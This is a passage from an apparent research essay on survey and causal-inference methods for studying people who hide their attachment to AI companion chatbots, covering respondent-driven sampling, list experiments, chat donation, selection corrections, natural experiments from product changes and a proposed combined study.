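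Participants pass on the coupons themselves, so they never have to give researchers anyone's name. But people who know many members are more likely to receive a coupon. Researchers therefore ask each participant how many members they know, *d*, and weight the answers:

estimated share = sum of 1/*d* for participants with the trait / sum of 1/*d* for all participants

In respondent-driven sampling, a woman who knows 20 other users counts a tenth as much as one who knows two. The method also assumes that people choose at random whom to recruit, according to *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026). Simulations in *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (Lu, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2010) showed a large risk of bias when people instead choose recruits for traits related to what the study measures. For example, a user might invite only friends who are happy with their AI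 partners.

Web-based respondent-driven sampling has a mixed record. *Applications and Recruitment Performance of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* covers 18 online studies, with samples ranging from 19 to 3,448 people. Thunnissen, Buffel and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tried the method with men who have sex with men in Belgium. They paid €10 for a ten-minute survey and €5 per recruit, and let each participant invite six others, but recruited only 193 of the 625 people they needed. Many of the men were tired of being studied and thought it was bad manners to share survey links. Two studies in Vietnam did better, and Thunnissen and colleagues suggest that people who face more stigma may be more eager to take part in research that could help them.

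Even a successful study gives imprecise results. *HIV Research with Men Who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. At that variance, a thousand recruits would give only as much precision as 100 to 200 randomly chosen people.

A more basic problem is that someone in love with a chatbot may not know another user, whereas a man who has sex with men has met at least one other member of the group. The man in Brazil had told nobody, so nobody could have handed him a coupon. His *d* might be zero, in which case the formula could not give him a weight.

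The Belgian study gives some reason to think that participants can recruit isolated people. They recruited 25 men who had sex only with occasional partners, the study's stand-in for men with only anonymous partners. Community representatives had expected men who did not identify as gay, and often took part anonymously, to be outside any network. Among chatbot users, though, most recruitment chains would probably run through the forums that researchers already recruit from. In a Swedish study, *Implementation of Web-Based Respondent Driven Sampling*, 94% of participants already belonged to a web community.

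No published study of AI companions appears to have used respondent-driven sampling. Some have used referrals without the method's statistical weights. For instance, Pang and colleagues interviewed a friend of an earlier participant, and *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* asked people to share its questionnaire online. The full method might help reach people in invite-only groups.

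### Privacy and wording

The easiest improvement is to let people answer without an interviewer. *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, a randomised trial in rural South Africa, found that people who entered their own answers reported the most sensitive sexual behaviours about 2 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 45%. They also skipped more questions. Pew and Elon already survey people online, so they probably get most of this benefit already. Teenagers who answer at home may still need a screen that their parents can't see.

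The wording of a question can make an admission feel more ordinary. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) first asked students whether they knew anyone who had cheated, then asked how often they had done it themselves instead of requiring a yes-or-no confession. A survey about chatbots could do the same, but "how often" implies that everyone does it, and might lead people who aren't paying attention to report something they haven't done.

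Surveys should also ask about acts before labels. HIV researchers learned to do this with people who reject the usual names for what they do. The survey in *Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala* was open only to women who had sold sex in the past 30 days, whatever they called themselves. A chatbot survey could ask whether someone has, in the past month, gone to a chatbot when upset, told it something they had told nobody else, said goodnight to it, or felt distressed when they could not reach it. Only at the end would the survey ask whether they consider this a relationship.

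In Elon's survey, 32% of companion users had discussed their feelings with AI, but only 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Some of the rest may have avoided the label, but many people discuss their feelings with ChatGPT without growing attached to it. Questions about acts therefore work best in combination, and the question about distress comes closest to measuring attachment.

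### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing which of them did it. Researchers randomly split a sample into two groups. The control group sees four statements, such as "I cooked from a recipe this month" and "I visited a museum this month". The treatment group sees the same four plus "I talked to a chatbot for company this month". Both groups report only how many statements are true. If the control group averages 1.90 and the treatment group 1.94, the difference of 0.04 means about 4% of people talked to a chatbot for company.

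With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of that difference is

√(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval would run from about −5% to 13%. Researchers would need 20,000 people in each group to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 0.4 points. Some users would deny it, but if the true rate is 4%, denial can lower the estimate by at most 4 points, which is less than the list experiment's standard error. List experiments make more sense for common behaviours that many people hide. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias these are meant to remove is often under 10 points.

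*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) proposes asking everyone directly and using the list experiment only to estimate how many of those who say no actually engage in the behaviour. This improves precision when many people admit the behaviour. If only 2.4% do, the estimate for nearly the whole sample still depends on the list experiment, and the standard error barely falls. The method also assumes that nobody falsely says yes, which is unsafe to assume in an opt-in panel.

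The list experiment closest to the topic of AI companionship is about undisclosed AI use in online research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how many workers on Prolific had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 said how many statements were true on each of two lists, only one of which included the sensitive statement, so each person's answers counted towards the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other. The team had piloted the other statements so that few people would find all or none of them true. The list estimate was 14.2%, with a confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, so the gap between the two methods could easily be chance.

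### Randomised response

Randomised response hides each answer behind chance. In one version, each person privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. A yes could just mean that someone rolled a one. Researchers know how often that happens, so they can work back to the true share:

true share = (observed yes rate − forced-yes rate) / probability of a truthful answer

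If 19.3% of people say yes, the true share is (0.193 − 0.167) / 0.667, or about 4%.

Randomized response is more precise than a list experiment, but it depends on people following odd instructions. Someone who does not use chatbots for company may refuse to say that they do, even when the die roll requires it. If one in ten of the people told to say yes says no instead, the estimate falls from 4% to 1.5%.

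A newer version, the crosswise model, avoids forced answers. It pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in January or February", and people say only whether their two answers are the same or different. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that the crosswise model is thought to be more prone to random answering than other designs. Someone who picks at random affects the estimate as if they had a 50% chance of being a user. If a tenth of people do this, a true rate of 4% is estimated as 8.6%.

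Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested these methods against known behaviour. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play dice games in which they could lie to win $2. In one game, the researchers recorded each roll, so they knew who had cheated. They then asked players whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three randomised methods. None of the three did better overall than the direct question. The crosswise model got more cheaters to admit it, but also made more honest players look like cheaters. Earlier studies had assumed that higher estimates were more truthful, so they could not have detected this problem.

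The table compares the methods for 2,000 people and an estimate of 4%, assuming everyone follows the instructions. The figures for two lists are based on the precision Sehgal and colleagues achieved.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.4 | 3.1% to 4.9% |
| Randomised response with a die | 1.3 | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Two lists per person | 2.3 | −0.5% to 8.5% |
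| One list per person | 4.5 | −4.8% to 12.8% |

No published study appears to have asked people about AI companionship with either technique. *Hidden Topics* (2026) describes list experiments about AI, but the respondents were language models.

### Checking answers against donated chats

In data donation, users give researchers their chat histories, which show what they wrote even if they don't remember it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited on Prolific used their right under European data protection law to request their ChatGPT records, then uploaded them to the researchers' website.

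Sehgal and colleagues found a large gap between chat records and survey answers. Among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who had donated their histories, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with at least one Prolific study, compared with the 11% to 14% estimated from the survey. The donors and survey respondents were different people, and the donors had completed about 1,750 tasks each on average, so a few labelling errors could have inflated the 68.4%. Only 13.5% of donors had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their tasks. Survey respondents may have forgotten rare use or thought it didn't count, and a promise of anonymity can't fix that. Someone who turned to a chatbot for comfort only once, months ago, could forget it just as easily.

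Researchers can also use chats to test what people believe about their relationships. *RealCompanion* (2026) reports that only 3.4% of messages from ten companion users depended on anything said earlier. Users might still value being remembered, which is a reason to collect both their chats and their answers.

Many people refuse to donate their chats. Only 21% of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed shared theirs for $20. Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, which probably favoured people who are good with computers. Hwang and colleagues offered $15 to users of Replika and Character.AI, and 167 of 303 (55%) shared their records. Chen and Hiniker got chats from most of their participants after interviewing them, which suggests that trust matters. However, people who agree to discuss a romance in an interview are already unusually open.

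Donors also choose what to leave out, and much of what they give may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

Nobody knows how people who refuse to donate their chat histories differ from those who donate. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share a second set of records. The 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't. But because all 767 had donated their chats, researchers can learn little from this comparison about the 2,117 eligible people who never did. Statistical corrections for refusal can help only to the extent that researchers know something about the people who refused.

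Better privacy might persuade some reluctant users to donate their chats. Zhang and colleagues used a language model on their own computers to summarise chats, but then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the summaries. A stricter design would run the software on the participant's device and send researchers only counts, such as how many conversations included a pet name, which the participant could inspect first. But researchers could no longer read a conversation to check whether the software had mistaken a short story for a confession. A trial could randomly offer people one version or the other and compare how many donate.

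Data donation could also reach people who would avoid a study of AI relationships, if researchers invited ordinary ChatGPT users to a study of how people use chatbots. Pew found that 8% of chatbot users use them for companionship, and at that rate 300 donors would include about 24 such people. But OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, so a sample of 300 would probably include none of them.

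### The ethics of looking for people who hide

A study invitation can expose someone before they agree to take part. If a husband sees "Your AI relationship study" on his wife's phone, he learns something she may have wanted to keep private. A neutral subject line avoids this, but people still need to know what the study is about before they answer questions or share their chats.

Consent to link records is harder to get right. When Sehgal and colleagues asked for the second set of records, the invitation did not say that the team had chosen people because of their earlier ChatGPT donation. The consent form said only that it might use a coded identifier to connect answers "to prior research records". The university's ethics board approved this. In a study that could reveal a hidden romance, researchers should name the records they plan to link, even if more people then refuse.

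Recruiting through friends carries risks. *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* describes a survey in which recruitment fell sharply after arrests of gay rights activists and alleged homosexuals. Users of AI companions are more likely to face mockery or an argument with a spouse than arrest, but anyone who receives a recruitment coupon still learns that someone knows their secret. Paying participants for each recruit also gives them a reason to pressure reluctant friends.

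Researchers can often ask participants for less private information. An ethics board advised Hwang and colleagues to accept a screenshot of a companion's avatar as proof of use, so that nobody had to share private chats to take part. For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, the researcher posted in companion communities only after their moderators agreed.

Anonymity can conflict with a duty to help. Among the donated Character.AI conversations in which people disclosed the most about themselves, 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Researchers who remove every identifying detail cannot contact someone in danger, but keeping those details means a leak could expose people's secrets. Researchers should at least decide in advance whether to keep identifying details, tell donors whether a human will read their chats, and give everyone the number of a crisis line.

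Researchers normally ask a parent's permission before surveying teenagers, which can expose the use a teenager is hiding. A form about AI companions may prompt the parent to ask questions the teenager has been avoiding. A broader survey of phone and internet use would be less revealing, provided the form tells parents that the survey includes questions about chatbots and that they will not see the answers.

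## Ways to separate the chatbot's effect from who uses it

Even a sample that reaches hidden users cannot show how much of their loneliness or distress the chatbot caused. Researchers can try to correct for self-selection statistically, or they can design a study that is less biased by it. Statistical corrections are inexpensive because they use existing data, but each one relies on an assumption about what the data are missing.

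### Weighting

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving each respondent a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

If women under 30 are 20% of companion users but 40% of survey respondents, weighting counts each of them as half a person. This restores the balance of age and sex, but it treats the young women who answered as typical of those who did not. Suppose half of all young women with AI companions are ashamed of it, and the ashamed ones answer a third as often as the others. They will make up 25% of the young women in the sample instead of 50%, and halving every young woman's weight will not change that share.

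Researchers could also weight by loneliness if a good probability survey had measured how lonely companion users are. Weighting by shame is harder, because ashamed people would also be missing from the survey used to set the weights. Weighting works better for dropout, because researchers already have the first answers of people who leave a study and can give more weight to similar people who stayed.

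### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where unmeasured traits affect who takes part. It was meant for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to chat donation, it uses two equations:

donation score = *a* + *b* × (traits that affect donation) + *u*

outcome = *c* + *d* × (traits that affect the outcome) + *e*

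People donate if their score is above zero, and researchers see the outcome only for donors. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything unmeasured. If they are correlated, donors' outcomes will be unusual even after adjustment for measured traits. Someone who donated despite a low predicted chance in the first equation probably has a high *u*. The method calculates each donor's expected *u* and adds it to the second equation as an extra variable.

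To separate this extra variable from the ordinary ones, researchers need something that affects donation but not the outcome, such as a randomly assigned bonus. If they offer some people $10 for their chats and others $40, the amount changes who donates but cannot change past conversations. If people who donate only for $40 chat differently from those who donate for $10, researchers can extrapolate to people who would refuse even $40.

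Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model to correct for the fact that only 237 of their 1,131 Character.AI users donated chats. Everyone was offered the same $20, so the offer can't help explain who donated. The model predicts donation from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which are also in the equation for well-being. Because the model has no variable that affects only donation, the correction depends entirely on the assumption that the unmeasured terms follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

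The donor model's results look unstable. The 95% confidence interval for its intercept, the baseline level of well-being, runs from 0.61 to 6.71, compared with 4.31 to 4.83 in the full survey. The donor interval is about 12 times as wide, while the smaller sample alone would roughly double the width.

The donation equation also leaves out some of the best predictors of donating. In a separate analysis, people who confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate, and those with higher well-being or more intense use were less likely to. (The paper's text describes donors as more intense users, which contradicts its table.) Everyone had answered the well-being questions, so only the chats were missing for non-donors. The assumptions are therefore not very credible here, and the negative link between companion-like chats and well-being is best read as a result about donors.

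### Worst-case bounds

Bounds avoid these assumptions by giving the lowest and highest values that the missing data allow. About 220 of the 237 donors (92.9%) had at least one companion-like chat. If none of the 894 non-donors did, the share among all 1,131 users is 220/1,131, or 19.5%. If all of them did, it is 1,114/1,131, or 98.5%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people whose data are missing, here 79%.

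This range is too wide to be of much practical use, but it shows how little we can learn from the donated chats without further assumptions. Mild assumptions can narrow it a lot. In the survey, 51.0% of users described their chatbot as something like a friend or partner. If all of them had at least one companion-like chat, the lower bound rises to 51%. If non-donors were no more likely than donors to have had such a chat, the upper bound falls to 93%.

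### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between trusting a correction and assuming the worst. Researchers vary the doubtful assumption and see when the conclusion changes. The table shows results from the same data under different assumptions about non-donors' odds of having had a companion-like chat.

| Non-donors' odds compared with donors' | Share of all 1,131 users with a companion-like chat |
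|---|---|
| The same | 93% |
| Half | 88% |
| One fifth | 76% |
| One tenth | 64% |
| One twentieth | 51% |

The conclusion that most users had a companion-like chat is fairly robust to selection, which could overturn it only if non-donors were extremely different from donors. The software that labelled the chats could still be wrong.

The same approach works for confounding. If an unmeasured trait is either present or absent, the bias it causes is roughly

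bias = trait's effect on the outcome × difference in how common the trait is

In the Character.AI survey, naming companionship as the main purpose was associated with well-being 0.48 lower, about the same difference as for being single (0.47). An unmeasured trait as strongly linked to well-being as being single could not quite explain this result, even if every companionship user had the trait and nobody else did. A trait with twice as strong a link, as depression might have, would need to be about 51 percentage points more common among companionship users. That gap is large but not implausible, since people may turn to chatbots because they are depressed.

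### Enrolling people before or at first use

A better design can reduce the need for such guesses. Half of the Character.AI users in that survey had used the app for more than a year. The survey did not record how they had felt before they started, and it missed people who had stopped using the app early.

A new-user cohort fixes both problems by enrolling people before they start using a chatbot and following everyone who does, including those who stop after a week. This requires a large sample. If 3% of non-users began using a chatbot for company each year, researchers would have to follow 10,000 non-users for a year to see about 300 of them start.

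Enrolling people in a study on the day they sign up for a companion app is much cheaper, but it can make the app look helpful when it isn't. People may download the app on an unusually bad evening, and most would feel better a month later even without it. Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing these users with people who started something else that week for similar reasons, such as a journalling app or an online support group.

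Many members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had used ChatGPT for practical tasks before they became attached to it. A cohort that enrolled only people new to chatbots would miss most attachments of this kind, so it should also include people who already use a general-purpose assistant but not yet for company.

New-user cohorts account well for early quitting but only partly control for confounding. For example, a man who starts talking to Replika in the month his marriage fails differs from a man who does not, even if both were equally lonely at enrolment.

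### Letting some people choose

A preference trial randomly divides people into two groups. People in the first group choose between two options, such as a chatbot and a journal, while people in the second are randomly assigned one of them. Comparing the groups shows whether a chatbot is more helpful to people who want one than to people who don't.

Imagine that 40% of the people given a choice pick the chatbot, and that their loneliness falls by 6 points. Among people randomly assigned the chatbot, it falls by 3 points on average. About 40% of these people would also have chosen it, so the improvement among the rest must be

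(3 − 0.4 × 6) / 0.6 = 1 point

If the journal reduces everyone's loneliness by 2 points, the chatbot is 4 points better than the journal for people who want it and 1 point worse for people who don't. An ordinary trial would show only the average benefit of 1 point.

This calculation assumes that being allowed to choose does not itself make people feel better. Researchers can test this assumption by asking all participants what they prefer before randomly assigning them, as Shi and colleagues did in their experiments with five-minute conversations. A trial lasting months could do the same.

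Some people with an AI partner would refuse to join any study that might take it away. One variant of the randomised trial lets people with strong preferences choose their group and randomises only the rest. This keeps attached people in the study, but their results are open to the usual confounding because they weren't randomly assigned.

### Encouragement trials

Researchers can also leave everyone free to choose and randomly encourage some people towards one option, for example with a free subscription. The effect of use is then

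effect of use = effect of encouragement on the outcome / effect of encouragement on use

The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a real example, although it paid people to stop using AI instead of encouraging them to start. Assigning people to two weeks without AI reduced their loneliness by 0.099 standard deviations, but only 81% of those who finished the trial in that group avoided AI completely. If nobody in the comparison group gave up AI for two weeks, and partial abstinence had no effect, then complete abstinence reduced loneliness by 0.099/0.81, or about 0.12 standard deviations. If we also assume that everyone who dropped out went back to AI, only 70% complied and the estimate is 0.14.

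The formula works only if the encouragement affects the outcome solely by changing whether or how much people use the chatbot. A payment of $80 might cheer people up by itself, and an invitation to try an AI companion might make someone brood about being lonely.

Weak encouragement also makes estimates imprecise. Suppose researchers offer 2,000 people a free companion app and compare them with 2,000 others. The app is used by 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and average loneliness is 0.03 standard deviations lower in the first group. Dividing that difference by the 0.30 gap in use gives an estimated effect of −0.10 standard deviations. The division also more than triples the margin of error, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.11.

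The result applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changed. It does not cover people who would have found an AI partner anyway or people who would never try one. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, only 2,895 of the 7,900 ChatGPT users screened said they would give up AI for $40 a week.

### Following people who quit

In the year-long Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues included 108 people who had quit, which let them examine who leaves. Each standard deviation increase in initial intensity nearly doubled the odds of still being a user a year later. Using chatbots for companionship made almost no difference to those odds, and confiding in them had no clear effect. This suggests that companionship users did not quit at an unusual rate, at least among people who answered the second survey.

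The next step is to find out why people left and what they did instead. The paper describes the 108 both as having stopped using Character.AI and as no longer using chatbots, which isn't the same. A woman who moves her AI boyfriend to ChatGPT disappears from one company's records but continues the relationship. Researchers should therefore ask about all chatbots, and ask soon after people stop, before they forget why. They also need a way to reach people outside the app.

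### Sudden product changes

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone at once, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment because users did not choose it. The best-known case is Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* compared 3,072 Reddit posts from just before the change with 9,721 from just after. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022.

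The comparison with 2022 rules out a seasonal pattern, but not a change in who was posting. Daily posts quadrupled, so many of the later ones may have come from people who rarely posted until they had a complaint. The paper acknowledges that this part of its research cannot establish causation.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied many such changes together. They listed 30 events on 19 platforms and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of them, using 7.1 million posts and comments. Their model, an interrupted time series, has roughly this form:

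daily distress = usual level + existing trend + changes in unrelated forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

The unrelated forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant. At a typical event, the odds that a post sounded anxious jumped by 10% and the odds that it sounded suicidal jumped by 12%, though the 95% interval for the suicidal-language result just included no change. That jump was larger when the company had removed something that users relied on to sustain the relationship.

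The way Do and colleagues chose the events may exaggerate these results. Apart from shutdowns and complete losses of access, they included a change only if someone had documented a negative reaction to it, so they left out updates that nobody minded.

A forum can also sound more distressed because its members start posting about different topics. Fabes found emotional language in 67% of posts about the poster's own bot, but in only 15% of posts about bots in general. If a product change raised the share of posts about people's own bots from 45% to 60%, the share with emotional language would rise from about 38% to 46% even if nobody felt worse. Following the same people before and after the change would avoid this problem.

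The withdrawal of GPT-4o offers a possible comparison group. After a backlash, OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), so researchers could compare them with free users, who did not get it back. But people who pay are probably more attached, so the two groups might have reacted differently anyway. Studies of the protest are less informative about typical users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined how people in the #Keep4o movement described their loss, and users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to join that movement.

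It can also be unclear who has lost a companion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a forum member who knew of people who had moved their partners to GPT-5 but doubted it would work for their own. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of new AI rules in China, notes that users may not feel they still have the same companion even if the service and the data are kept. So company records might show continuous use by someone who is grieving.

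All these studies measure the effect of losing a companion, not the effect of having one. Distress after an update shows that people were attached, but not whether they would have been better off if they had never started using one. The Reddit data that Do and colleagues analysed stop two weeks after each event, when people may still be upset. A year later, those who had not replaced the companion might be lonelier than before or seeing more of their friends.

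Cut-off rules could help researchers study these longer-term effects. In late 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. Users aged 17 and a half and 18 and a half are probably similar in most respects, but only the younger ones lost access. Researchers could compare them over the following months, though the younger group would regain access at 18 and some would lie about their age. Replika's change also had a cut-off, because in March 2023 the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version. People who joined just before and just after that date were probably alike, but few would have had time to become attached.

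Studying what changes when a product is released comes closer to measuring the effect of having a companion. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to it, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out. Because the model was released widely, it is hard to find similar people who did not have it for comparison. If a company gave a new model to randomly chosen users a few months early, researchers could compare them with those still waiting.

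### Linking chat logs to surveys and health records

Chat logs show what people typed, surveys show how they felt, and health records show whether they received treatment. Linking all three for the same people would show, for instance, whether heavy late-night use comes before or after a first prescription for antidepressants. Health records also continue after someone stops answering surveys. In Denmark, every resident has a personal number that researchers can use to connect health registers.

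Chatbot accounts are tied to an email address or a phone number, not a health number, so someone has to link them to health records. A company could do this for all its users, but that could expose hidden relationships to people who were never meant to know about them. If researchers ask for consent instead, users again select themselves by choosing whether to take part.

Companies hold the full logs, know which users received which version of a model, and can decide which outside teams see the results. Users can work around this by sharing their own records. Zhao and colleagues asked participants directly for their ChatGPT usage data and obtained it from 326 of the 442 who answered the last survey. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the study's design or the decision to publish. Donated records still cannot show which hidden experiments a company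 was running at the time, so regulators may need to require companies to disclose those experiments.

### One combined study

No single design deals with all five filters, from starting to use a chatbot to staying in a study. A study that combines designs could cover more of them. The numbers below are illustrative.

Researchers would first screen 50,000 adults from a probability panel in a private online survey about everyday technology. The survey would ask about behavior, such as going to a chatbot when upset, before using words like "relationship". At Pew's rate of 4%, it would find about 2,000 people who already use chatbots for company. The researchers would follow up with them and with 20,000 people who do not, every three months for two years.

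Among the 20,000, perhaps 4,000 would say they might try an AI companion. The researchers would give a randomly chosen half of these people a free subscription, after checks to exclude anyone in crisis. Any participant who used a chatbot could donate their chats, or software-generated counts from them, for a bonus randomly set at $10 or $40. The researchers would also randomly select some of the people who stopped replying and try much harder to reach them, with a two-minute survey, a letter and a larger payment.

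| Part of the study | Filter it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Population screen | Joining, and partly admitting | Some people never join panels, and some users still say no |
| New-user cohort | Starting and becoming attached | Life events can lead to both chatbot use and loneliness |
| Random free subscription | Starting | It says little about people who would have started anyway |
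| Optional chat donation | Admitting | Some people refuse any bonus or remove the chats that matter |
| Intensive follow-up of dropouts | Staying | The people in the worst trouble may never reply |

Each part would also help correct problems in the others. The random bonus gives a Heckman model the variable that the Character.AI study lacked, and the reluctant dropouts show whether the usual weights are right. A list experiment in the screen would be too imprecise to correct the count for denial.

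Small effects would be hard to detect even in this study. With 2,000 people in each subscription group and the same take-up as in the earlier example, an effect would have to be about 0.2 standard deviations to be distinguishable from zero. Zhao and colleagues found an effect half that size. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would improve the precision, but probably not enough to detect an effect that small.

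The effect of attachment would still be the hardest to isolate. Researchers can randomly choose who is offered a chatbot or who gets a warmer version, but they cannot randomly assign anyone to become attached to it. If 1,200 people in the cohort started using a chatbot for company and one in ten became strongly attached, the study would have about 120 attached people, who would still differ from the rest in ways nobody had measured. Someone like the man in Brazil might admit to turning to a chatbot when upset, because the question does not mention romance. If he denied that too and declined to share his chats, the study would count him as unattached.
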